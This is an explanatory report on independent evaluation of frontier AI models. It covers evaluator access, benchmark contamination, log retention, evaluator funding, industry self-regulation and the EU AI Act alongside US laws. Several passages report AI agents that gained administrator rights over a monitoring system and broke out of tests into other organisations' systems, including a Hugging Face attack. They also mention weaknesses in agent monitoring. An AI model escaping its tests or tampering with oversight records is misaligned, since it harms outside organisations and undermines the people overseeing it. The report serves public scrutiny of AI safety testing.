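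Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the three say they never received a written explanation. A company has the right to investigate a leak of its model designs, and disappearing messages make it harder for an innocent employee to show what he said. But Korbak had to talk to the investigators to do his job, so a warning to avoid outsiders would have been useless to him. He now wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. A list of approved channels and subjects staff may not discuss would protect employees and make a real breach easier to prove.

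The effect on other staff is also uncertain. Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared that their phones would be searched for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC (2026), and Korbak gave a similar account. Both accounts are second-hand and come from people in a dispute with OpenAI, which says many of its researchers work productively with outside groups. Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That has not happened, since OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, but the agreement doesn't show how freely employees talk.

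METR lost an advocate inside OpenAI, whatever the reason for the dismissals. The Wall Street Journal reports that Korbak had warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from its intellectual property. Part of the bargaining over an evaluation therefore takes place among the developer's employees, without the evaluator.

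### When developers can see the test

Evaluators have their own records to protect, especially their test questions. A developer that knows the questions and answers can raise a model's score without making it more capable. In a safety test, the developer might instead train the model to refuse those particular questions, making it look less dangerous than it is.

The best-known dispute over this concerns FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the work, but Epoch disclosed this only on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was funding the project.

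Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, said in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. He acknowledged that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, but Besiroglu said it had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch also kept a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10 per cent of the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, because the released model was a different version and the two tests differed in computing power and the problems used. But suspicion was hard to dispel because OpenAI had given only a verbal assurance.

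A developer can also gain an advantage by taking a test many times in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website that shows visitors two anonymous answers to their question and ranks models by the votes. The study used about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few companies could test several unreleased versions of a model at once and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories.

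Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even when the models are identical, because each score includes some luck. If luck gives scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of two identical models will on average score about 6 points too high, the best of ten about 15, and the best of 27 about 20. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model on the site, and they scored 1,052 and 1,069. The gap was within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between the copies. Their simulations are less reliable evidence, since the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

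Large companies also received more of the site's data. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI got 20.4 per cent of it and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7 per cent. In an experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent. Its win rate on a test made from similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. A developer could use the data to climb the ranking without making its model much better in general.

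Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclosed this. LMArena, which runs the site, rejected the charge of unfairness and disputed some of the figures, including the share of comparisons that went to open models. It said that any provider could submit more models, that it had publicly described its testing of unreleased ones, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't use. That last point is a fair reason to keep a score private before a launch, but it doesn't remove the bias that comes from choosing the best of 27.

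Neither Epoch AI nor LMArena is a safety body, and the effects may differ in size for safety tests, but developers can gain an advantage in the same ways. Singh and colleagues point out that a company receives every question put to a model it runs on its own servers. An institute that tests such a model therefore shows its questions to the developer unless a contract or a secure environment prevents it. Private retesting could also mislead the public about safety. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault that each of three evaluators would independently miss half the time. A developer that hires one evaluator has a 50 per cent chance of a clean report. If it hires all three and chooses which report to publish, the chance rises to 87.5 per cent.

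### Checks on missing and leaked data

An evaluator can hold back part of a test from the developer and compare the model's scores on the two parts. If a model solves 80 per cent of the questions the developer has seen and 50 per cent of equally hard ones it hasn't, the developer has probably trained on the first group, deliberately or not. In a test of refusals, the warning sign would be a model that refuses the familiar questions but answers the new ones. The held-back set can't be too small, because with 50 questions and a true score of 50 per cent, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the comparison would miss a modest gap. Evaluators also have to keep writing questions, because a set that has passed through the developer's servers is no longer secret.

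For internal records, the equivalent is a fixed rule on what the developer keeps and for how long. The rule should select records by date and system rather than by content, so nobody has to decide which ones look important. The Hugging Face case suggests that 30 days is too short. The agents' activity ran from 8 to 13 July, and the investigators received the fullest set of transcripts on 15 August. If OpenAI had deleted transcripts after 30 days, the last of them would have been gone by 12 August. OpenAI also told the investigators it couldn't reconstruct the exact time of each action with the time and computing power available, so they had to estimate most of the times. A retention rule could require developers to record such details from the start.

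Keeping all logs costs money, and keeping customers' conversations also creates a privacy risk. Those objections are weaker for agents that a company runs in its own tests. The logs also need protection from the agents. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board, but could not rule it out. METR argued in an October post that companies should secure their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical systems.

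Evaluators can also publish a list of what they requested and what the developer refused. Kalkar and colleagues want every verification record to state what the review excluded and how this limits the conclusion. Wijk and colleagues partly did this by describing their broader request of 3 August and OpenAI's decision not to meet it at the time. For tests, the list has to start before anyone knows the results. Singh and colleagues recommend that a ranking site permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each provider to perhaps three versions at once.

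The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 why visible refusals can put pressure on a company. Suppose readers know that every developer has an incident log it could publish. The developer with the cleanest log will publish it, because readers would otherwise assume it was average. The remaining logs are then worse on average, so the developer with the next cleanest log has a reason to publish too, and so on until only the developer with the worst log stays silent. But Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this pressure can fail if readers don't know whether a company has the information. A developer with a bad log can then stay silent and be mistaken for one that never kept a log. A list of refusals therefore works best alongside a rule requiring developers to keep logs, so that everyone knows the logs exist.

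The list can't include requests that an evaluator never made for fear of not being invited back. Evaluators could avoid some of this by sending every developer the same request, so that no company could take a question as a sign of particular distrust. A developer could still refuse unless the law required it to answer, but readers could compare its refusals with those of its rivals.

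## Money, compute and staff

An evaluator with complete records still needs staff to read them, computing power to run tests and money to pay for both. The developer can pay the evaluator or supply only model access and usage credits, and donors or a state can also cover the costs. Many evaluators combine these sources. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the developer controls the terms whether it pays for an evaluation or only agrees to one. An evaluator that refuses fees therefore still depends on the developer, though the developer has less leverage over it.

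### Fees from the developer

Apollo Research generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends this as a way to build an evaluation industry similar to established industries, at least until better mechanisms exist. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, and it takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of its evaluation.

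A fixed fee can still influence an evaluator that hopes for another contract. Suppose a contract is worth $1 million a year, and a critical report would cut the chance of renewal from 90 to 60 per cent. Publishing the report would then cost the evaluator $300,000 in expected income in the next year alone. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor in this position has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" The risk is smaller for an evaluator with many paying clients, but there are only a few frontier developers to sell to.

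On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing safeguards and trying to make models misbehave. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic also funds Accenture's work directly.

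Accenture is too big to need the money, since its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year and even $200 million a year from Anthropic would add only about 0.3 per cent. Its other business with Anthropic probably matters more. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to sell services around Claude and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Faculty reported a serious fault in Claude, it would be criticising a product that Accenture, its parent company, helps customers adopt.

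On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. Their minimum conditions, as listed in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or pay it according to its findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. Some of the letter's backers run evaluators that compete for the same work, so they would gain from excluding a large rival, but their objection is still sound.

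Financial auditors have faced the same objection. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit. Evidence on whether those services corrupt audits is mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors who earned more from such services were no less willing to warn that a client might fail, and suggested that auditors stayed honest because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations. AI evaluators also have reputations to lose but don't yet face comparable lawsuits, so the second finding may not apply to them.

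Anthropic has acknowledged part of the problem, saying that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term and that it was paying Accenture because the work was urgent. The deal is non-exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that Anthropic would appoint other evaluators and that Accenture would work with other developers. A second evaluator examining the same models could catch something that Faculty missed or played down, but Accenture would still have an interest in selling Claude.

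### Free access instead of a fee

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It has accepted model access and what it calls "significant free tokens" from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. METR's early work relied on the same kind of help. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* described non-public access and compute credits from several companies, but no formal arrangements or commitments to continued access.

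Credits give an evaluator less freedom than cash because they pay only for the issuing developer's models. METR can't spend them on salaries, rented servers or tests of a rival's models. A developer can also let them run out without cancelling a contract or giving a reason. METR's staff also use the credits for their own engineering, so losing them would slow much of METR's other work.

Working unpaid doesn't guarantee an evaluator good terms either. Tom's Guide reported that when METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. METR also needs developers' cooperation for most of its assessments. It labels 19 of the 22 risk assessments it lists up to September 2026 as partnerships. It labels the other three, which cover open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, as having no company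 involvement.

### METR's donors

METR's income has grown quickly. In October 2024 The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, committed about $38 million to a joint project by METR and the research organisation RAND (RAND, 2024). METR received $13.6 million in contributions that year. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months.

The money comes from foundations, wealthy individuals, pooled charitable funds and the UK AI Security Institute. METR's *Why donate?* argues that a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. METR refuses donations made by employees of frontier companies or at their direction. This rule excludes some natural donors, because some Anthropic employees have pledged part of their shares to charity.

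Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. For example, METR has received donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic. A donor with shares in Anthropic could lose money if a METR report damaged the company. But METR could survive the loss of any one donor, and it has published criticism of Anthropic. In March 2026, for example, it described several new vulnerabilities in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents.

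Donors who fear an AI catastrophe might also prefer alarming results. METR has published some less alarming ones, including a randomised trial in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. A few such examples can't rule out donor influence, but they make it less likely that METR publishes only results its donors would like.

A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office. The Office is a regulator, and developers already hesitate to share information with it. The contract may make them more careful about what they share with METR, even if METR keeps its evaluations separate from its work for the Office.

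### The cost of testing without credits

METR might be able to buy its own tokens with its new funding. The cost of a large evaluation depends mostly on how long each attempt runs. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 tasks and lets it try each ten times, for 2,000 attempts. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it charged $5 per million tokens the model read and $25 per million it wrote. If an agent reads nine tokens for every one it writes, the average price is 0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $25, or $7 per million tokens.

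The table also shows a price five times as high, because developers can charge much more for their most capable models. The longer attempts use 73.1 million tokens each, which is GPT-6.2 Astra's median on the British institute's Zero Energy test.

| Tokens per attempt | Total for 2,000 attempts | Cost at $7 per million | Cost at $35 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 20 billion | $140,000 | $700,000 |
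| 73.1 million | 146 billion | $1.0 million | $5.1 million |

Staff would cost roughly as much as the longer test at the lower price. METR's job postings offer up to $503,000 a year, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Ten people on that salary would cost about $840,000 for two months, bringing the total for one evaluation to about $1.9 million. Six such evaluations a year would have used about four fifths of METR's 2024 contributions, but would take only about 16 per cent of the $71 million.

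These figures are rough. Testing a model both with and without safeguards would double the compute. But developers often discount text that an agent sends repeatedly by about 90 per cent. If the discount applied to everything the agent read, the average price would fall from $7 to about $3 per million tokens.

METR could therefore probably pay commercial prices for much of its testing if a developer stopped giving it credits. But an unreleased model has no commercial price, so METR would still need the developer's permission to test it.

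### The British institute's resources

A government institute doesn't have to please donors or paying clients, but ministers decide its budget. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year (about $88 million) and more than 100 technical staff. Those are large resources for an evaluator but very small compared with a frontier developer's. According to CNBC, leading developers have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute alone in 2024, about 80 times the institute's annual budget. Anthropic expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in evaluation capacity alongside Accenture, which is more than twice the institute's budget.

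The gap in computing power is also wide. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, which the institute shares with universities and other users. xAI's first Colossus data centre already had about 100,000 chips in 2024.

Testing a model takes far less compute than training one, so the institute doesn't need to match these figures. By the estimate above, even the longer evaluation at the higher token price would use about 6 per cent of its annual budget. The gap matters more when several developers release models in the same month, or when a company can offer a researcher several times a civil servant's pay.

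### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's members both fund it and run it. An operating board of their representatives oversees its work, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. The Forum's *Our purpose* explained that its founders also planned an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) nonprofit, the American tax category for business associations, although it doesn't lobby.

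In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists one board member from each, four of whom worked in policy or external affairs. If each has one vote and decisions need a majority, disciplining one company would take the votes of four of its five rivals. Each rival would also know that the same rule could later apply to it.

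To join, a company has to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. The Forum has groups working on biological risks, cybersecurity, the security of AI systems and companies' safety frameworks, and it publishes technical reports. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum also helped set up the AI Safety Fund, which began in 2023 with more than $10 million from companies and philanthropists for outside research.

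This work can be valuable because a company that learns of an attack on a rival can check its own systems. But the Forum has no known power to delay a launch or inspect a member's models without permission, and there is no publicly known case of it punishing a member. Expulsion would also be a weak threat. xAI was not a member in 2025, yet it signed a testing agreement with the American government the following year. Members that agreed to hold back a product might also break competition law.

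A body funded by its members can sometimes discipline them. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes how the institute's criticism of Philadelphia Electric helped force out the company's top managers in 1988. By then, the federal regulator had already shut the company's Peach Bottom plant. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no such backing from a regulator. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that companies in the programme were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The Forum is closer to the chemical programme, because no regulator acts on its judgments.

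### A small pool of experts

Evaluators can raise money faster than they can hire. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR was short of talent rather than funds. It had about 35 employees at the time, according to Business Standard, and CNBC counted fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026. METR's *Careers* promises base salaries competitive with those of top AI companies, but METR can't offer shares in a company that may soon be worth a trillion dollars. The evaluation workforce is growing, though. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026.

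Because so few people have the right experience, many have worked for both developers and safety bodies. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR. Geoffrey Irving, who led research at the British institute, had worked at both companies too. Elizabeth Kelly directed the US AI Safety Institute when it signed its 2024 agreement with Anthropic, and she joined Anthropic the following year. People also move between evaluators. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation for Redwood, now appears on METR's staff list.

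Staff moves between developers and evaluators can help the evaluators. Someone who has worked at a developer knows which records exist and which excuses are plausible. Evaluators' former staff can also argue for access from inside a company. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak was at the British institute and Mikita Balesni was at Apollo Research. Both later joined OpenAI, where they argued for better access for evaluators. OpenAI dismissed them, which shows that a company may distrust such ties as much as outside critics do.

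But people who have worked together for years may share blind spots. Kalkar and colleagues argue that current plans for independent verification focus on catastrophic risks from frontier models and neglect everyday harms in areas such as hiring. Some of them work for an organisation that evaluates such uses, so they would benefit from a wider focus. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against letting a few entities control oversight, although his company would be subject to that oversight.

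Sharing a background with developers doesn't always make evaluators sympathetic to them. *Wired* reported that Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in 2025 after complaining that it was drifting towards advocacy. He now works at METR. People who leave a company because they disagree with it may judge it more harshly than outsiders do. Either way, an evaluator's view of a company partly reflects which people left the company and why they left.

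Career incentives are harder to see, because an evaluator who goes easy on a future employer may not notice doing so. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, found that credit-rating agencies gave inflated ratings to companies that later hired their analysts. But DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that US Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined law firms that defend clients against the commission had generally won tougher outcomes, perhaps because toughness showed their skill.

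AI evaluation staff who hope to work for a developer could have an incentive to be either rigorous or lenient. A developer that wants to find its own faults will hire someone who is good at finding them, while one that wants a quiet launch may prefer someone who has been easy to work with. An evaluation organization can keep staff away from companies in which they hold shares, as Apollo does, but it can't easily tell who hopes to work for a developer. A ban on joining a developer for a year or two after leaving would remove some of the temptation but make it harder for METR to recruit people who already have offers from those companies.

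## Laws that oblige developers to submit to evaluation

Evaluators without legal powers have to work with whatever developers agree to give them. A law can punish refusal with a fine or the loss of a market. This makes failing to reach an agreement worse for the developer, so the evaluator can get better terms. A law can also settle arguments inside the company. If the company has to hand over its training records, an employee who wants to show them to outsiders no longer has to win over a colleague who worries about trade secrets.

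A duty to undergo evaluation helps less the more choices it leaves to the developer. A company that must hire an evaluator gives up very little if it can choose the evaluator, decide what the evaluator sees and ignore the report. The European Union's AI Act leaves developers much less choice than any American law does, and most of the American laws don't require developers to undergo evaluation.

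### What the European Union can demand

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can request documents, obtain access to a model, require a company to reduce risks and fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

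Article 92 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, allows the Office to evaluate a model only in two cases. The first is when the developer's answers to the Office's questions aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies. The second is to investigate a risk to the Union as a whole, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In both cases the Office must first consult a board of national representatives.

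Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a developer has little say over the terms once the Commission demands access to its model. The Commission chooses the means of access, the deadline and the minimum speed at which the model must respond. It can ask for the model's trained parameters, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and any access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity, which helps keep the test questions private. Evaluators who depend on voluntary access rarely have that protection.

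The Commission also picks any outside experts, from an open call or from the scientific panel. A developer can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission may dismiss the expert because of the objection only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria.

Finding independent experts may be harder than overruling a developer's objections. The Commission has to consider whether an expert had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and Accenture have made agreements with Anthropic or OpenAI in that time. These contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission could still appoint METR. If it applied the rule strictly, it would exclude much of the small group that knows how to do this work.

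Deep access also doesn't guarantee that the public will learn anything. The experts must protect business secrets and other confidential information, and the Office may publicise its enforcement measures only in some cases, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. METR has no legal right of access to Anthropic, but its contract lets it publish findings without the company's approval. An expert working for the Commission could have more access than METR but be less free to disclose what they find.

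The strongest penalty is the loss of the European market. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In an emergency, it can block a model on preliminary evidence of a breach, before opening formal proceedings. A developer that earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU would lose about 3.3 per cent of its annual turnover if its products were blocked there for two months, more than the largest possible fine.

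### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office began by sending companies letters requesting information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents developers in Europe, so he probably has more direct knowledge of the letters. Some of the letters asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

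Mätzler writes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In the part of the Act that covers AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. Mondaq describes requests to developers of general-purpose models as binding, with fines for companies that don't answer. The difference may not have mattered this time, since Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that every company had replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

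The replies did not fully inform the Commission about the summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their tests and into other organisations' systems. On 6 November it asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen saying that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that developers sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, which limits what a duty to report can reveal.

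In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information", so it had not yet used its power to demand access to a model from either company. The European cybersecurity agency, which got Mythos 5 by negotiation, has no such power under the Act.

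It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers think the exemption applies here, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official argued that the rules apply once a model escapes from its test and affects the EU market, as happened in the Hugging Face attack. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad reading will lead to the first court battles. Bloomberg's sources suggest a narrower argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

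The exemption matters beyond this case because evaluators most want to test a model before release. If the Act doesn't apply to a model until it is on the market, the Commission may have to ask for early access, as other evaluators do. It could still use its powers over a developer's older products as leverage, since a company that expects years of scrutiny has a reason to stay on good terms with its regulator.

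Proceedings can also be slow. The Commission opened an investigation into Google's search results under another law, the Digital Markets Act, in March 2024. It fined the company a total of €890 million under that law in July 2026, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). This shows that the Commission is willing to fine a large American company, but if an AI case took as long, the model would be obsolete by the time of the decision. A developer might therefore accept a later fine in order to launch now. Emergency measures would avoid the delay, but they require both preliminary evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

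### Mandatory audits in Illinois and voluntary schemes elsewhere

In Kalkar and colleagues' October survey, Illinois is the only American state that has made evaluation compulsory. Its law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but the law does not name a body to approve them. The audits' value will depend on how courts and officials interpret those two requirements, what an auditor can insist on seeing and what happens after a bad report.

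California nearly imposed a similar duty two years earlier. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then asked an expert group for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the group produced, favoured a "trust but verify" approach with third-party evaluations but did not endorse any bill.

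California's new laws regulate evaluators but do not require developers to be evaluated. Under SB 813, an organisation can be designated an independent verification organisation (IVO) by showing a state agency its expertise, independence and methods. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register by 2029. A designated evaluator may find it easier to persuade a customer or a judge that its work is sound, which gives developers some reason to use one.

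Connecticut is running a pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs to check AI systems against its own risk standards. Participation is voluntary. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful. An Ohio bill would let the attorney general license IVOs and revoke the licence of any that loses its independence or uses obsolete methods.

### Congress and the White House

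The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would go further than Illinois. It would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce. Developers could therefore choose only among licensed evaluators and couldn't refuse evaluation.

A discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also provides for assessments twice a year, with CAISI as the main body licensing evaluators. This would give the centre formal power over evaluators, which it has never had over developers. But after its leadership and publishing troubles of 2026, it might struggle to judge other organisations' methods. The draft would override some state AI laws. If it overrode the Illinois law and Congress then weakened the federal duty, developers could have fewer obligations than they do now.

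Anthropic has circulated its own draft. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would allow government action only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model. The harm would have to be at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A high threshold protects companies from officials who might block a product over a minor fault. But if an evaluator reported a serious risk two years away, the developer would face no legal consequence, even if the risk would take two years to fix.

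Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays Financial Times reporting that Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Their majorities may help a new version of the bill, though President Trump could veto it.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and doesn't define independent evaluation, so each company can decide who evaluates it and how deeply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers by breaking public promises, but this promise is so vague that a company could keep it with only a shallow evaluation.

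| Measure | Status | Must developers undergo evaluation? | Who approves or chooses the evaluator? | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, if the Commission orders it | The Commission | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; possible market withdrawal |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 | No approving body named | Audits cover catastrophic risks |
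| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | A state agency designates IVOs | Evaluators must show expertise, independence and documented methods |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | No | Auditors register with the state | Registration by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | No | The state approves up to five IVOs | Verification can support a company's defence in civil cases |
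| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | No | Not applicable | Study only |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | No | The attorney general would license IVOs | The state could revoke a licence |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Yes, twice a year | CAISI would license IVOs | Would override some state laws |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026; lapses in January 2027 unless passed | Yes, twice a year | The Department of Commerce would license IVOs | Assessments cover catastrophic risks |
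| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Voluntary promise | The developer | No definition of independent evaluation |

### Rewards for volunteering

A government can reward developers for submitting to evaluation instead of compelling them. In Connecticut, a verified company can use the result as evidence if someone sues it. Suppose a developer faces a $500 million claim, and verification cuts its chance of losing from 20 to 15 per cent. The verification is worth $25 million to it on average, many times the $1.9 million or so that a large evaluation might cost.

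The developer gets the same protection from a lenient evaluator as from a strict one. Approving only five evaluators eases this problem because the state can watch each of them closely. The protection is also limited to evidence, so a court can still find that a verified system caused harm. Full immunity would be much riskier, because a developer with a clean report would have less reason to fix a fault that the evaluator had missed.

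Legislators have also considered protecting evaluators from lawsuits. The Great American draft would shield IVOs except in cases of wilful misconduct. Developers then couldn't use the threat of an expensive lawsuit to soften a critical report, but victims also couldn't sue an evaluator that had carelessly approved a dangerous model. Fear of lawsuits may help keep financial auditors honest, and AI evaluators would lack it. Brundage and colleagues want narrower protection that covers good-faith research and auditing that follows established practice and leaves no gap in liability.

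Governments are also large customers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that they make audits a condition of public contracts, with stricter requirements for systems used in health and defence. This could influence a developer outside the courts' jurisdiction, if the government is willing to go without its product. There are only about five frontier developers, so a defence ministry that excluded two for refusing an audit would have little competition left for its contract. Ministries may therefore waive the condition for the developer they most want, probably the one with the most powerful model.

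Insurers have a better reason than developers to want a strict evaluation, because they pay if something goes wrong. American insurers have used inspections since the nineteenth century, when Hartford Steam Boiler began to examine the boilers it covered. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require frontier developers that want public contracts to carry explicit cover for AI risks. They also suggest that governments quickly decide whether insurers may exclude such risks from ordinary policies. Two of them work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the AI insurance market.

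Insurance works less well for the largest disasters. An insurer with a policy limit of $1 billion loses $1 billion whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to distinguish between them. It will pay for inspections to prevent common, moderate losses, but has less reason to pay for inspections aimed at the rare, enormous losses that most worry safety bodies. The richest developers may also prefer to carry the risk themselves if insurers ask for too much access.

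### When the developer hires its own auditor

A developer can easily satisfy a legal duty to be evaluated if it can find one lenient auditor, however many strict ones there are. New York gives drivers a similar choice by requiring emissions tests but letting them pick the garage. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied about 28 million of these tests. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. AI developers have far more at stake than these drivers, so they have more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

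Licensing can exclude the worst auditors if the licensing body checks their work afterwards. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms. A public body could also assign an auditor to each developer, so developers could not choose their own. Illinois has adopted neither measure, though it has a year before the audits begin.

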